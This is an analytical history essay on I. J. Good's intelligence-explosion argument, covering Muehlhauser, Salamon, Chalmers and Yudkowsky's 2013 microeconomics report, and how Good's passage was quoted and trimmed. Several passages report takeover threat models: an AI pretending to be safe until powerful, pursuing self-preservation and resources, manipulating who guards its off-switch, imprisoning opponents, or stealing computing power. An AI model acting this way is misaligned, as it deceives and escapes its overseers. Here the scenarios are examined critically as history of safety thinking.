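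They feared that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive, and did not expect it to act from malice. An unsafe AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They proposed an AI that would keep its benevolent motives through perhaps a million changes to its own code. They did not want to lock in today's values, since an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might instead learn what people value by watching them and asking questions.

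### How the passage changed Muehlhauser's mind

Muehlhauser described his first encounter with Good's passage in *My Own Story*, the first chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He had grown up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a popular blog about atheism. An interest in rationality led him to LessWrong around mid-2010, where he read the passage. It "ran me over like a train", he wrote, because it was "clearly true" and followed from things he already believed. After a week of looking for counterarguments, he accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept advancing.

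He put his other projects aside and spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He then left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley, where the Institute hired him.

The passage probably owes some of this effect to its form, because a reader who accepts Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine can accept the conclusion that there would be an intelligence explosion before noticing that it also requires the machines to keep improving. Muehlhauser had to rely on his beliefs about scientific progress to conclude that the first such machine would be built.

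He found the passage on a site that had grown out of Yudkowsky's blogging, so he, at least, came to Good through the Institute's circle rather than through Chalmers. Within about two years he was running the Institute and writing many of its introductions to the subject.

Muehlhauser imagined a critic of his story saying that he had lost one epic mission to save humanity and gone looking for another. He conceded that this was partly true, though he didn't recall ever feeling that the return of Christ was near. On the discussion page for his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader advised him to keep religion out of it, since the most common criticism of the singularity was that it was like a religion.

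*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* does not reach Good's argument until the thirteenth of the fifteen chapters on its contents page. That chapter, "Intelligence Explosion", comes after several on how people reason badly. Muehlhauser withdrew his first version of it because he was not happy with it.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument

Luke Muehlhauser's most careful statement of the argument is the chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon for the 2012 Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. They referred readers to Chalmers for a fuller treatment of the feedback loop and concentrated on why machines should get so far ahead of people.

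Their first reason was that a mind gains several advantages from being software. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body can supply, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, and nobody can move a brain to faster hardware. Neurons also fire so slowly that a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on doing many things in parallel.

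Copying may matter more than any of these. Training an engineer improves only that engineer, but if one AI becomes 10 per cent better at its job, its owners can replace every other AI with a copy of it and make them all 10 per cent better. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the conflicts that make large human organisations inefficient. An AI with more money could rent more hardware and run more copies, whereas a person whose salary rises a hundredfold can't work a hundred times as many hours a day.

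Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be enormously expensive and to need teaching like a child. If its owners can copy what it has learned, only the first machine needs to be taught. The second then costs only as much as its hardware, which makes his intelligence explosion much more affordable.

These advantages make it plausible that machines could far surpass people, but they give less support to the proportionality thesis. Moving to faster chips or renting a warehouse of hardware brings a large gain, but an AI may be able to do this only a few times. After a sequence of machines had made all these gains and far surpassed us, each further improvement could still be smaller than the last.

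Their second reason was that an AI would probably have a motive to improve itself, even if nobody told it to. Muehlhauser and Salamon drew on work by Omohundro and Bostrom, who had argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Greater intelligence is one example, since it would probably help an AI to cure malaria, win at chess or make its owner rich. For the same reason, an AI would probably also try to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep its present goals.

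This fills a gap in Good's argument, which barely addressed motive, and partly answers Chalmers's worry that the machines might not want to create successors. But self-improvement takes time and resources, so an AI with an hour to finish a task has no reason to spend a day becoming better at it. The same argument also gives an AI that wants to keep its present goals a reason not to build a more intelligent successor until it can be sure that the successor will share them.

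The loop starts once people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. The AI then has the ability and a reason to improve the intelligence it uses for design. This is a better starting point than Chalmers's AI+, which need not be good at design, and a much lower threshold than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### The last 1 per cent

Muehlhauser and Salamon added that humans would slow progress until AI could do all the work of designing AI. If an AI can do a tenth of that work at superhuman speed, the other nine tenths still go at human speed and hold everything up. As the AI takes over more of the work, each additional 1 per cent matters more than the one before, and the last matters most because it removes the human bottleneck completely.

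Suppose a team needs 100 days to design a new AI, doing one task after another, and a machine is 1,000 times faster at every task it can do.

| Share of the work the machine does | Days needed | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 90.01 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50.05 | 2.00 |
| 51% | 49.05 | 2.04 |
| 98% | 2.10 | 47.7 |
| 99% | 1.10 | 91.0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1,000 |

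Each extra 1 per cent of automation saves about a day. When the job takes 50 days, saving a day makes the team 2 per cent faster. When it takes two days, saving a day nearly doubles the speed, and the final step from 99 to 100 per cent multiplies the speed by eleven. Steady progress in automation could therefore make little difference for years and then a great deal in a short time.

The calculation holds only if the machine can speed up every part of the work. If 5 of the 100 days are spent on experiments that take the same time whoever designs them, the machine still needs 5.1 days in total, and the work goes less than 20 times faster instead of 1,000 times. The last tasks to automate may also be the hardest, so the final 1 per cent could take as long to automate as the 50 per cent before it.

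Good's passage skips this stage because his machine can do all the design work from the start. The calculation helps explain why later writers, who start from weaker machines, can still expect a sudden change.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also observed that "self" is a misnomer in "self-improvement". An AI might edit its own code while running, write a new AI that runs separately, or work with other AIs on the next generation. All of these would count as an intelligence explosion. This broader account is closer to Good's 1965 passage, in which machines design better machines. It is also harder to refute, because an AI whose own code is too tangled to modify safely could start again with a clean design.

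### Good's other papers

In March 2012 Muehlhauser posted two histories of thinking about AI risk to LessWrong. The first was a narrative that ran from Butler to the Institute and included some frank criticism of Yudkowsky, who had written in 2006 that there were no major works to cite on the subject. Muehlhauser listed dozens of works that Yudkowsky could have cited in a 2001 paper, including three by Good, from 1959, 1970 and 1982.

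Muehlhauser also thought that Vinge had popularised Good's intelligence explosion and had probably done more than anyone else to start discussion of AI risk, especially online. He credited Chalmers's paper and the journal issue about it with finally making AI risk a "mainstream" topic in analytic philosophy. He gave no figures to support either judgement, but he had little reason to understate his own Institute's part. The main achievement he claimed for the Institute was building a community through its Summits and Yudkowsky's blogging. Its academic output had been small, and he reported that it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011.

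The second history is a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Muehlhauser posted under the username lukeprog (2012). It lists new ideas and arguments by date, up to 1993. Good's 1965 passage has no entry of its own. Muehlhauser dated both the intelligence explosion and the need to give machines human-friendly goals to Good's 1959 report. He mentioned 1965 only as the year Good named the intelligence explosion. In a November 2013 comment, he added that Good's 1951 review had already hinted at the idea.

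The timeline also includes a similar idea that predates Good's, though it concerned complexity rather than intelligence. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed automata that build other automata. Below a "critical size", he thought, each would produce something simpler than itself. Above it, the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that were more complex and more capable. Good used both the critical size and the explosion ten years later. Nothing in the timeline shows that he knew of the lectures, and both men could have taken the analogy from nuclear physics.

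Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, is the most interesting of the papers that Muehlhauser recovered. It appeared in the first volume of a journal of environmental studies. Much of it is a forecast of computing, in which Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. He repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably come within a few decades, but he now wanted someone to start an association to consider the dangers. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Muehlhauser wrote in his first history that no such association existed until either 1991, when a group of futurists founded the Extropy Institute, or 2000, when the Singularity Institute began.

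Good also explained in 1970 why people couldn't rely on switching the machine off. As lukeprog quotes him, the machine could recommend that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

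Good's 1970 scenario is a serious problem for the final condition he set in 1965, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In the scenario, the machine begins its takeover by giving people such advice, recommending who should stand beside the switch. Good does not seem to have made the connection himself, but anyone who accepts the later argument should be less willing to trust a machine's instructions for controlling it.

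In a third passage from 1970, Good considered what would be lost if machines replaced humanity. Their society might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines can't be conscious, it would be a zombie world with nobody to find it interesting. Good gave such a world a value of zero. He ranked it above many human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, because he gave those societies a negative value. Muehlhauser presented the passage as an early case of "pointless" optimisation by a superintelligence, and referred readers to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In doing so, he read a later worry into the passage. Yudkowsky feared a machine that pursued a worthless goal, while Good was asking whether anything has value if nobody experiences it.

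By 1982 Good had turned to making machines ethical. He observed that philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and wondered whether designers had to wait for them. He could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve the problems. This is circular in the same way as the final condition, since people would have to trust the machine first.

His other 1982 proposal has held up better. Designers would give a machine many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics. From these, the machine would have to work out general theories detailed enough to apply in most realistic situations. The Institute's 2010 briefing contains a similar idea about learning human values from people, but does not cite the 1982 paper.

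Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote for LessWrong, doubted that the timeline had been worth Muehlhauser's time. He wrote that most readers had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first thought of an argument did not help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He thought that showing how many people had contributed could reduce unwarranted hero worship and help in estimating how often people reach such conclusions independently. One reader of the first history had already reported, perhaps not quite seriously, that it had cut his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent.

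There had also been a remote chance that Muehlhauser would find a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he said he did not. If so, the Institute's circle had reached the ideas in Good's later papers without reading them, and those papers can't explain much about how its thinking developed. The 1965 passage is different because Vinge, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had all used it.

Another reader objected that the timeline was selective because it left out everyone who was sceptical. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the reader answered that people rarely bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. The reader had a fair point about using the timeline as evidence, since it shows that several clever people had the same worry over 130 years but not how many people heard it and thought it silly.

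### From "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion"

The Institute's introductions at first used the word "Singularity", as its own name did. *FAI FAQ draft*, a draft answer for a FAQ on Friendly AI, is titled with the question "What is the Singularity?" and lists the intelligence explosion first among the three meanings Yudkowsky had distinguished in 2007. The Computer History Museum's biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, which dates from his time as director, lists a "Singularity FAQ" and an online book, "Facing The Singularity". The book's preface was online under that name in 2011.

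Kurzweil's popularity had made the word "singularity" a problem for the Institute. The LessWrong post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* explained that the word had once meant an intelligence explosion or an event horizon, but that after the success of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, most people took it to mean accelerating change. The post mentioned a friend in Britain who never used the word when talking about AI risk, because people he knew thought that kind of singularity was "a bit mental". It conceded that the technical literature often still used the word for an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers did.

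Muehlhauser says the book was published under its present title, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, in 2013. The revision was uneven. In the opening of the first chapter, he still predicts that machines will surpass human abilities this century, calls this event the "Singularity", and adds that the prediction does not depend on Kurzweil's accelerating change. The contents page has nearly the same opening, but with "intelligence explosion" in place of "Singularity" and without the remark about Kurzweil, which the new term had made unnecessary.

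The substitution avoided the need for an explanation but made Good's term less precise. On the contents page, Muehlhauser uses "intelligence explosion" to mean machines surpassing human levels of ability, which could happen even if human engineers did all the design work. He also names Good there among the luminaries who "warned us about this". That description fits Good's views in 1959 and 1970 better than his view in 1965, when he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

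At least one reader disliked the change and complained on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* that "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal. The reader called the book an emotional piece of writing, with a personal journey and a utopian ending.

The Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Singularity Summit, and that the Institute had agreed to change its name as part of the deal. Muehlhauser described the Institute's years of building a community as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and planned to spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013.

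The new name followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said that it had made the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name. The name also suited its turn towards technical research. The announcement did not mention Kurzweil or the several meanings of "singularity", although concern about these had helped to change the book's title. On 28 February MIRI announced a new website and said that its design reflected a shift away from "movement-building".

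## Yudkowsky's 2013 restatement as a question of returns

On 29 April 2013, MIRI announced Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky quoted Good's passage on the first page and remarked that many people had since questioned Good's "unquestionably". He referred readers to Chalmers and to Muehlhauser and Salamon for replies to those who thought an explosion impossible in principle. He considered it an open question how much further improvement an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and he called this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

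Yudkowsky quoted the 2012 version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis and drew a more general question about returns from it. His question allows more answers than accepting or denying a thesis, because returns can vary in size, in how many rounds they last, and in whether they arrive within seconds or decades. Yudkowsky also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had surveyed models of technological speed-up in 2010 and found a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion.

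Yudkowsky called the subject microeconomics because it concerns agents that choose where to invest. An AI could get more computers, get faster ones or improve its own algorithms, and would presumably choose whichever gave the best return. To study the returns by themselves, he assumed an AI that wants to improve as fast as it can and meets no new obstacles. Chalmers had done much the same with the phrase "absent defeaters". Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a circular argument in which someone says that an explosion doesn't matter because regulators would prevent it, and then that the regulators don't matter because an explosion is impossible.

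### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky returned to Fermi's 1942 reactor, which he had used in his 2008 chapter. For an AI, *k* is the average amount of further improvement that one improvement produces. Suppose that improvements come in rounds and the first is worth one unit.

If *k* is 0.9, successive improvements are worth 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their total never exceeds ten units. If *k* is 1.0006, the value in Fermi's reactor, the improvement after 100 rounds is only about 6 per cent larger than the first. If *k* is 2.3, which Yudkowsky gave as a rough figure for a nuclear bomb, the improvement after ten rounds is more than four thousand times as large as the first.

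In Chalmers's thesis, if δ is a fixed number of points, each gain equals the one before, so *k* is 1. If δ is a ratio and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, each gain is 1.1 times the one before, so *k* is 1.1.

The reactor also shows that *k* alone does not determine how fast a reaction grows. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from a splitting uranium atom are delayed, because they come from the later breakdown of its fragments. Without them, *k* in Fermi's reactor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Its growth therefore depended on the delayed neutrons, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which arrive at once, had given a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi's team ran the reaction for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000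 times, which at that rate would have taken 1.4 seconds.

An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement is like Fermi's reactor, while one that can rewrite its code or rent more computers can start the next round almost immediately. Yudkowsky's fast explosion therefore requires both a large *k* and short rounds.

He meant the comparison only as an illustration, and wrote in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that "no argument by analogy is intended". Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but nobody understands thinking well enough to make such a calculation for an AI. An AI might also work around whatever was slowing it down, unlike uranium held in check by a control rod. And *k*, which is constant in the sums above, would probably vary in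 an AI, since each improvement changes both the AI and the improvements that remain to be found.

### Three cases

Yudkowsky described three positions, each with an argument and a scenario, and cautioned that they were points on a spectrum.

He called the case where *k* is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that most interesting problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, because there are too many possibilities to search and people find the easy improvements first. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone. A million copies would achieve only slightly more than one, so it would be cheaper to keep employing people.

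In this case, an AI that puts in *w* units of work gets back log(*w*). If the logarithm is to base 10, putting in 1,000 units returns 3. If the AI adds these to the original 1,000 and puts in 1,003, it gets back 3.0013. If it then puts in 1,003.0013, the return is still 3.0013 to four decimal places. The AI would need to put in a million units to double the original return to 6. Near 1,000 units, each extra unit of work returns about 0.0004 of a unit, so *k* is nearly zero.

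The stall, however, depends on how one counts the returns. In Yudkowsky's formula, each return replaces the last one. If the AI instead adds each return to its total, it grows slowly but doesn't stall, going from 1,000 units to about 4,400 in a thousand rounds.

The second case, "intelligence combustion", has a *k* slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, although it is full of clever people who reinvest what they gain. Proponents of this view see no reason why replacing brains with computers should change this. Any one AI would also be a small part of an economy of seven billion people, so most of its improvements would come from others. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubled every month or every year, and people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson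 had not confirmed it.

In the third case, the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky repeats his earlier argument about protected levels, that farming, science and computing never improved the brains behind them, whereas an AI could make its own mind larger, faster and better designed. Its growth should therefore be much faster than any in human history. In the scenario, an AI improves its code and buys or steals computing power until it is clever enough to design molecular machinery, which it uses to build faster hardware.

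The argument for combustion depends on the assumption that growth with improvable minds will resemble growth without them. Yudkowsky defended the opposite assumption, on which the argument for explosion depends, by comparing ways of using a fixed amount of computing power. He thought that larger or faster minds would achieve more than extra minds of the same kind, and better-designed minds most of all, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human engineer. He complained that Hanson's model of an economy of copied human minds allowed only for more workers. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean thinking it negligible.

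### Evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns was still the argument from human evolution that he had used in 2008. By the dates he now gave, natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. He concluded from the shorter second interval that steady selection pressure had produced steady or slightly accelerating gains. In an AI, the pressure would come from its own intelligence and would increase with every gain.

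Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that three named fossils don't show how much intelligence rose between them. To fill this gap, he relied on a graph of brain sizes over time and on signs such as tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, an approach he admitted was "waving my hands".

A more serious objection is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger as our ancestors competed more with their wits. Steady gains could then hide the fact that further gains were getting harder. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. If carriers of a mutation have a proportion *s* more offspring than average, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. With a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time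 is 768 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. So the benefit of each mutation can't have shrunk very much, or evolution would have slowed drastically.

This is a good reply, but it measures benefit in offspring, not in intelligence. If everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny gain in intelligence could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky conceded that to the extent this happened, we can infer less from the record about an AI, which gets no such reward for being slightly better at a problem.

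Yudkowsky also considered Chalmers's worry that intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded in their case. He thought it hardly applied to the last few million years. He asked readers to imagine a crowd of lockpickers with five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, whatever its difficulty, because anyone who got stuck on one ran out of time. Similarly, if our existence required several wildly improbable steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The period since *Australopithecus* is about a thousandth of that history, so it probably contains none of them.

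Even if Yudkowsky was right about all this, steady returns under constant pressure imply only exponential growth, like the world economy's, once the pressure comes from intelligence itself. He pointed out in a footnote that exponential growth isn't necessarily fast. At 0.25 per cent a year, his figure for recent growth in American productivity, doubling takes about 280 years. We can't infer an AI's growth rate from fossils, because nobody knows how many years of natural selection are equivalent to an hour of an AI's work. Yudkowsky observed that a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, while natural selection needs hundreds of generations to spread one mutation. That makes a high rate plausible. But the evolutionary record itself is evidence against a fizzle, and is little help in deciding whether to expect combustion or an explosion.

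### Brains and chess

Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky argued that most of the difference in intelligence probably lies in how the brain works. If size had been enough, evolution could have enlarged the brain of *Australopithecus* much sooner.

Yudkowsky drew a subtler conclusion, which he picked out on LessWrong as an idea readers would not have met before. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution should have saved the energy and produced a smaller brain. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before.

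Yudkowsky said that the inference shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also mixes two returns, the intelligence gained from a larger brain and the offspring gained from greater intelligence. He noted that von Neumann had only one child. The growth in brain size also seems to have ended. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people today have unusually large heads that did their mothers no harm at birth, so there has probably been no strong recent pressure for larger brains. At least one of the two returns may therefore have levelled off at about the human level, where the argument about AI begins.

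Another difficulty is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may have come from a one-time gain. Humans can pass on knowledge through speech and writing, so a moon landing reflects the work of many generations as well as individual brains. An AI more intelligent than us might not gain anything comparable, because we have already crossed that threshold. Yudkowsky accepted that there had been such thresholds, but doubted that a species as young as ours had crossed all the important ones. He pointed out that people still can't copy their skills into one another or rewrite their own brains. His doubt is reasonable, though he also admitted that past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

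Running the same chess program on exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, only linearly, which taken alone seems to favour a fizzle. But better programs made an enormous difference. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, a fifth of the computing power. It would have been expected to take about 95 per cent of the points against Deep Blue.

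People wrote that better program, so the comparison shows that large improvements were possible, but not that a chess program, or any AI, could find them. Chess is also only one narrow skill. And the straight line is partly a product of the Elo scale, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds, say, 60 points, it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.4. Returns that look logarithmic in Elo points therefore follow a power law in odds. Chalmers's problem of choosing a scale for intelligence arises even in chess, where skill is measured unusually well.

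Yudkowsky also used chess to argue that adding more minds brings poor returns. In 1999 Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from young chess stars, and he won after four months. Yudkowsky thought the team lost much of its combined brainpower because its members could communicate only in words, while AIs might copy skills directly. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions during the game, and that this substantially weakened the evidence.

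### Curves that history could rule out

Growth is exponential in some of these examples and much slower in others. Yudkowsky warned against picking the example that best fits one's expectations and calling it the precedent for AI. This was his main complaint about Hanson's method of comparing the next transition with farming and industry, which he had already disputed in their 2008 debate. Kurzweil compared the transition with the growth of computing power, a LessWrong commenter compared it with failed predictions of a new world, and each thought the comparison obvious.

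Yudkowsky preferred to look for the causes behind the curves, and borrowed an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, inflation and unemployment had seemed to move in opposite directions. When the American central bank accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relationship changed. Yudkowsky thought past growth curves might fail in the same way, since human brains of nearly constant design had produced all of them. Hanson answered that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones.

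Yudkowsky's proposal partly met this demand. Everyone with a view on the intelligence explosion would first state it as curves relating investment to results, precisely enough for others to calculate the consequences, and then say which past observations rule out which curves. Next, someone would put the rival views into a common format and list the assumptions behind each. The last and hardest step would be to build one model broad enough to include the truth, give more weight to simple curves, and update the model on the evidence.

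Yudkowsky gives an example of a curve that the evidence rules out. If progress towards human intelligence always required exponentially more hardware, even with better wiring, brains would have had to grow, say, a hundredfold between *Australopithecus* and us. They grew only about fourfold. But this evidence covers only the range of intelligence that evolution has produced. A curve on which the required hardware rises slowly up to the human level and steeply after it would also fit, and Yudkowsky could exclude it only by arguing that such a bend would be an unlikely coincidence.

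Yudkowsky did not carry out even the first step of the programme. He gave no unit for cognitive improvement, and without one nobody can assign a value to *k*. Asked to define intelligence, he offered "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to achieve goals in many fields without wasting computation, but he doubted that this definition suited the problem. He also had no figures for AI systems improving AI, such as researchers could collect by 2025 and 2026. When Thorstad later argued against the singularity hypothesis, he had to begin by specifying which quantity was supposed to grow.

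Yudkowsky was also unsure how capable a machine would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine was sufficient but far more than necessary, since natural selection had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. At the lower end, existing optimising compilers and artificial evolution had not set off an explosion. At the upper end, he imagined a machine with John von Neumann's ability, running very fast and in many copies, and argued that if it couldn't build something better than itself, then neither could people. His best guess was that the threshold lay somewhere between the two, though he said this rested mostly on ignorance.

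Yudkowsky expected to get answers to only a few questions from a finished model, mostly a yes or a no. He expected a fast explosion, and thought a good model would probably either support that view or leave the answer at "Dunno". He didn't think any model could date the arrival of AI. His median estimate was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, who had worked with him on the Institute's 2010 briefing, and the two were still trying to work out why.

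## What changed in the wording between 1965 and 2013

On the first page of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky quoted three sentences from Good and put a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make". Good had put a comma there and continued for another sixteen words, adding the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky did not mark the omission. Chalmers had also left out the condition without marking it in 2010, as had Awret in his introduction to the 2012 symposium and Muehlhauser in his draft book and his March 2012 history of AI risk.

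The blog post *Good 1964* transcribes the whole paragraph, including the bracketed references to Good's earlier writings and two closing sentences in which he complained that people seldom made "this point" outside science fiction. Omitting these changes little, but omitting the condition changes Good's claim. He wrote that people need not invent anything more *if* the machine is docile, whereas the shortened version implies that this is true whatever the machine is like.

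Some writers kept the condition. Vinge (1993) quoted it in full in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his well-known essay, then, after an ellipsis, added a sentence from Good's conclusions saying that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Tyler also kept the condition in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, an undated online essay, and marked the omitted references with bracketed ellipses. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, stopped where Yudkowsky did but marked the cut. He then criticised other people for making the same cut, and printed the complete sentence a few paragraphs later.

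| Text | Date | Use of Good | Where the quotation stops | Sign of a cut | Paraphrase of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Quotation | After the final condition | Dots, then a later sentence | A runaway whose worst consequences Good did not pursue |
| Yudkowsky's essay on three schools | 2007 | Name only | – | – | Technology that improves intelligence closes a loop |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk | 2008 | Citation only | – | – | An AI rewrites the parts of itself that do the thinking |
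| Chalmers | 2010 | Quotation | "need ever make" | None | A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than they are at designing machines |
| Muehlhauser's *BOOK DRAFT* | Undated, after Chalmers | Quotation | "need ever make" | None | A serious argument that all-powerful machines are likely |
| Muehlhauser's history of AI risk | March 2012 | Quotation | "need ever make" | None | Control may pass from humans to machines unexpectedly fast |
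| Awret | 2012 | Quotation | "need ever make" | None | Good predicted a technological singularity |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter | 2012 | Citation only | – | – | An AI that is better than people at designing AI improves the intelligence it designs with |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | Quotation | "need ever make" | None | A machine builds a smarter version of itself, which does the same |
| Barrat | 2013 | Quotation | "need ever make", then the whole sentence | Dots | A machine repeatedly improves itself or makes smarter machines |

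### Who copied whom

The shortened passage that Chalmers quotes was circulating around the Institute's events at least three years before his paper. In September 2007 a user of the news site Slashdot called runamock used it to announce that year's Singularity Summit. Wood (2008) opened an August blog post, *Anticipating the singularity*, with the same passage and wrote that a chill had gone down his spine when he first read it. Chalmers cites Vinge's essay, but if he took the passage from there he must have trimmed it himself.

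The shortened passage may have an older common source in Kurzweil's popular book of 2005. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) presents the shortened passage as something to which Kurzweil "calls attention", and his book is early enough for runamock and everyone later to have taken it from there. This is only a guess, because the 2023 paper doesn't show where Kurzweil himself ended the quotation.

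A shared stopping place is weak evidence of copying, because "the last invention that man need ever make" sounds like an ending. Good, a Bayesian statistician, would have compared the probability of the match with and without copying. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who shortened the passage independently would stop at those words, and that everyone who copied the short version would. The match is then only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as probable with copying as without it, which raises even odds of copying to five to three.

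The evidence that Awret took Good's passage from Chalmers is much better. Right after the quotation, Awret has a seventeen-word sentence about how Vinge introduced the term "singularity", which appears word for word two pages into Chalmers's paper. He then mentions a 1932 story by John Campbell, which Chalmers also mentions, and a little later openly quotes a long extract from Chalmers. Awret was introducing a symposium on Chalmers's paper, so the borrowing is unsurprising, and he almost certainly took Good's passage from it too. He did not copy carefully. His first sentence has "ultra-intelligent" where Chalmers has "ultraintelligent", and when he explains AI++ he compares humans with ants, where Chalmers used a mouse.

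Muehlhauser's draft book probably depends on Chalmers as well. The best clue is the comma after "intelligence explosion" in Good's passage. The transcription of Good's paper has it inside the quotation marks, in the American style, while Chalmers's British journal put it outside. *BOOK DRAFT* also has it outside, although Muehlhauser put commas inside the quotation marks in his own sentences. The draft then quotes Chalmers's definitions of AI, AI+ and AI++ and his numbered premises. Muehlhauser had first read Good's passage on LessWrong, but it looks as if he pasted these words from Chalmers or from someone who had copied them from Chalmers.

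In his March 2012 history, the comma is back inside, although he reused the draft's sentence about Samuel Butler almost unchanged. Either he took Good's words from another copy or somebody tidied them.

Yudkowsky's source is the hardest to identify. In his 2013 report, the title of Good's paper links to a web transcription on a site called Accelerating Future, but he may have taken the text from somewhere else. On the same page he recommends Chalmers's paper, which contains exactly the same shortened passage. The comma inside his quotation marks doesn't help identify the source, because an American institute would have put it there anyway. He did not learn of Good from Chalmers, because he had named Good in 2007 and cited the 1965 paper in his 2008 chapter.

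### From designing machines to rewriting oneself

Good's ultraintelligent machine designs "even better machines". In most of the later paraphrases, the thing that improves is the machine itself.

Yudkowsky made this change in 2008 in a passage that does not quote Good. As Tyler reproduces it, Yudkowsky gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to think that an AI might become more intelligent very fast. He put "(Good 1965.)" directly after that sentence, and then described an AI that rewrites its own cognitive functions. A reader who did not look up the reference would assume that the rewriting came from Good. Yudkowsky did not point out that he was changing what gets improved, although in another remark that Tyler quotes, he did point out a change in who does the improving. There he said that Good "only talked about AI", and then he extended the idea to people with brain-computer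 interfaces.

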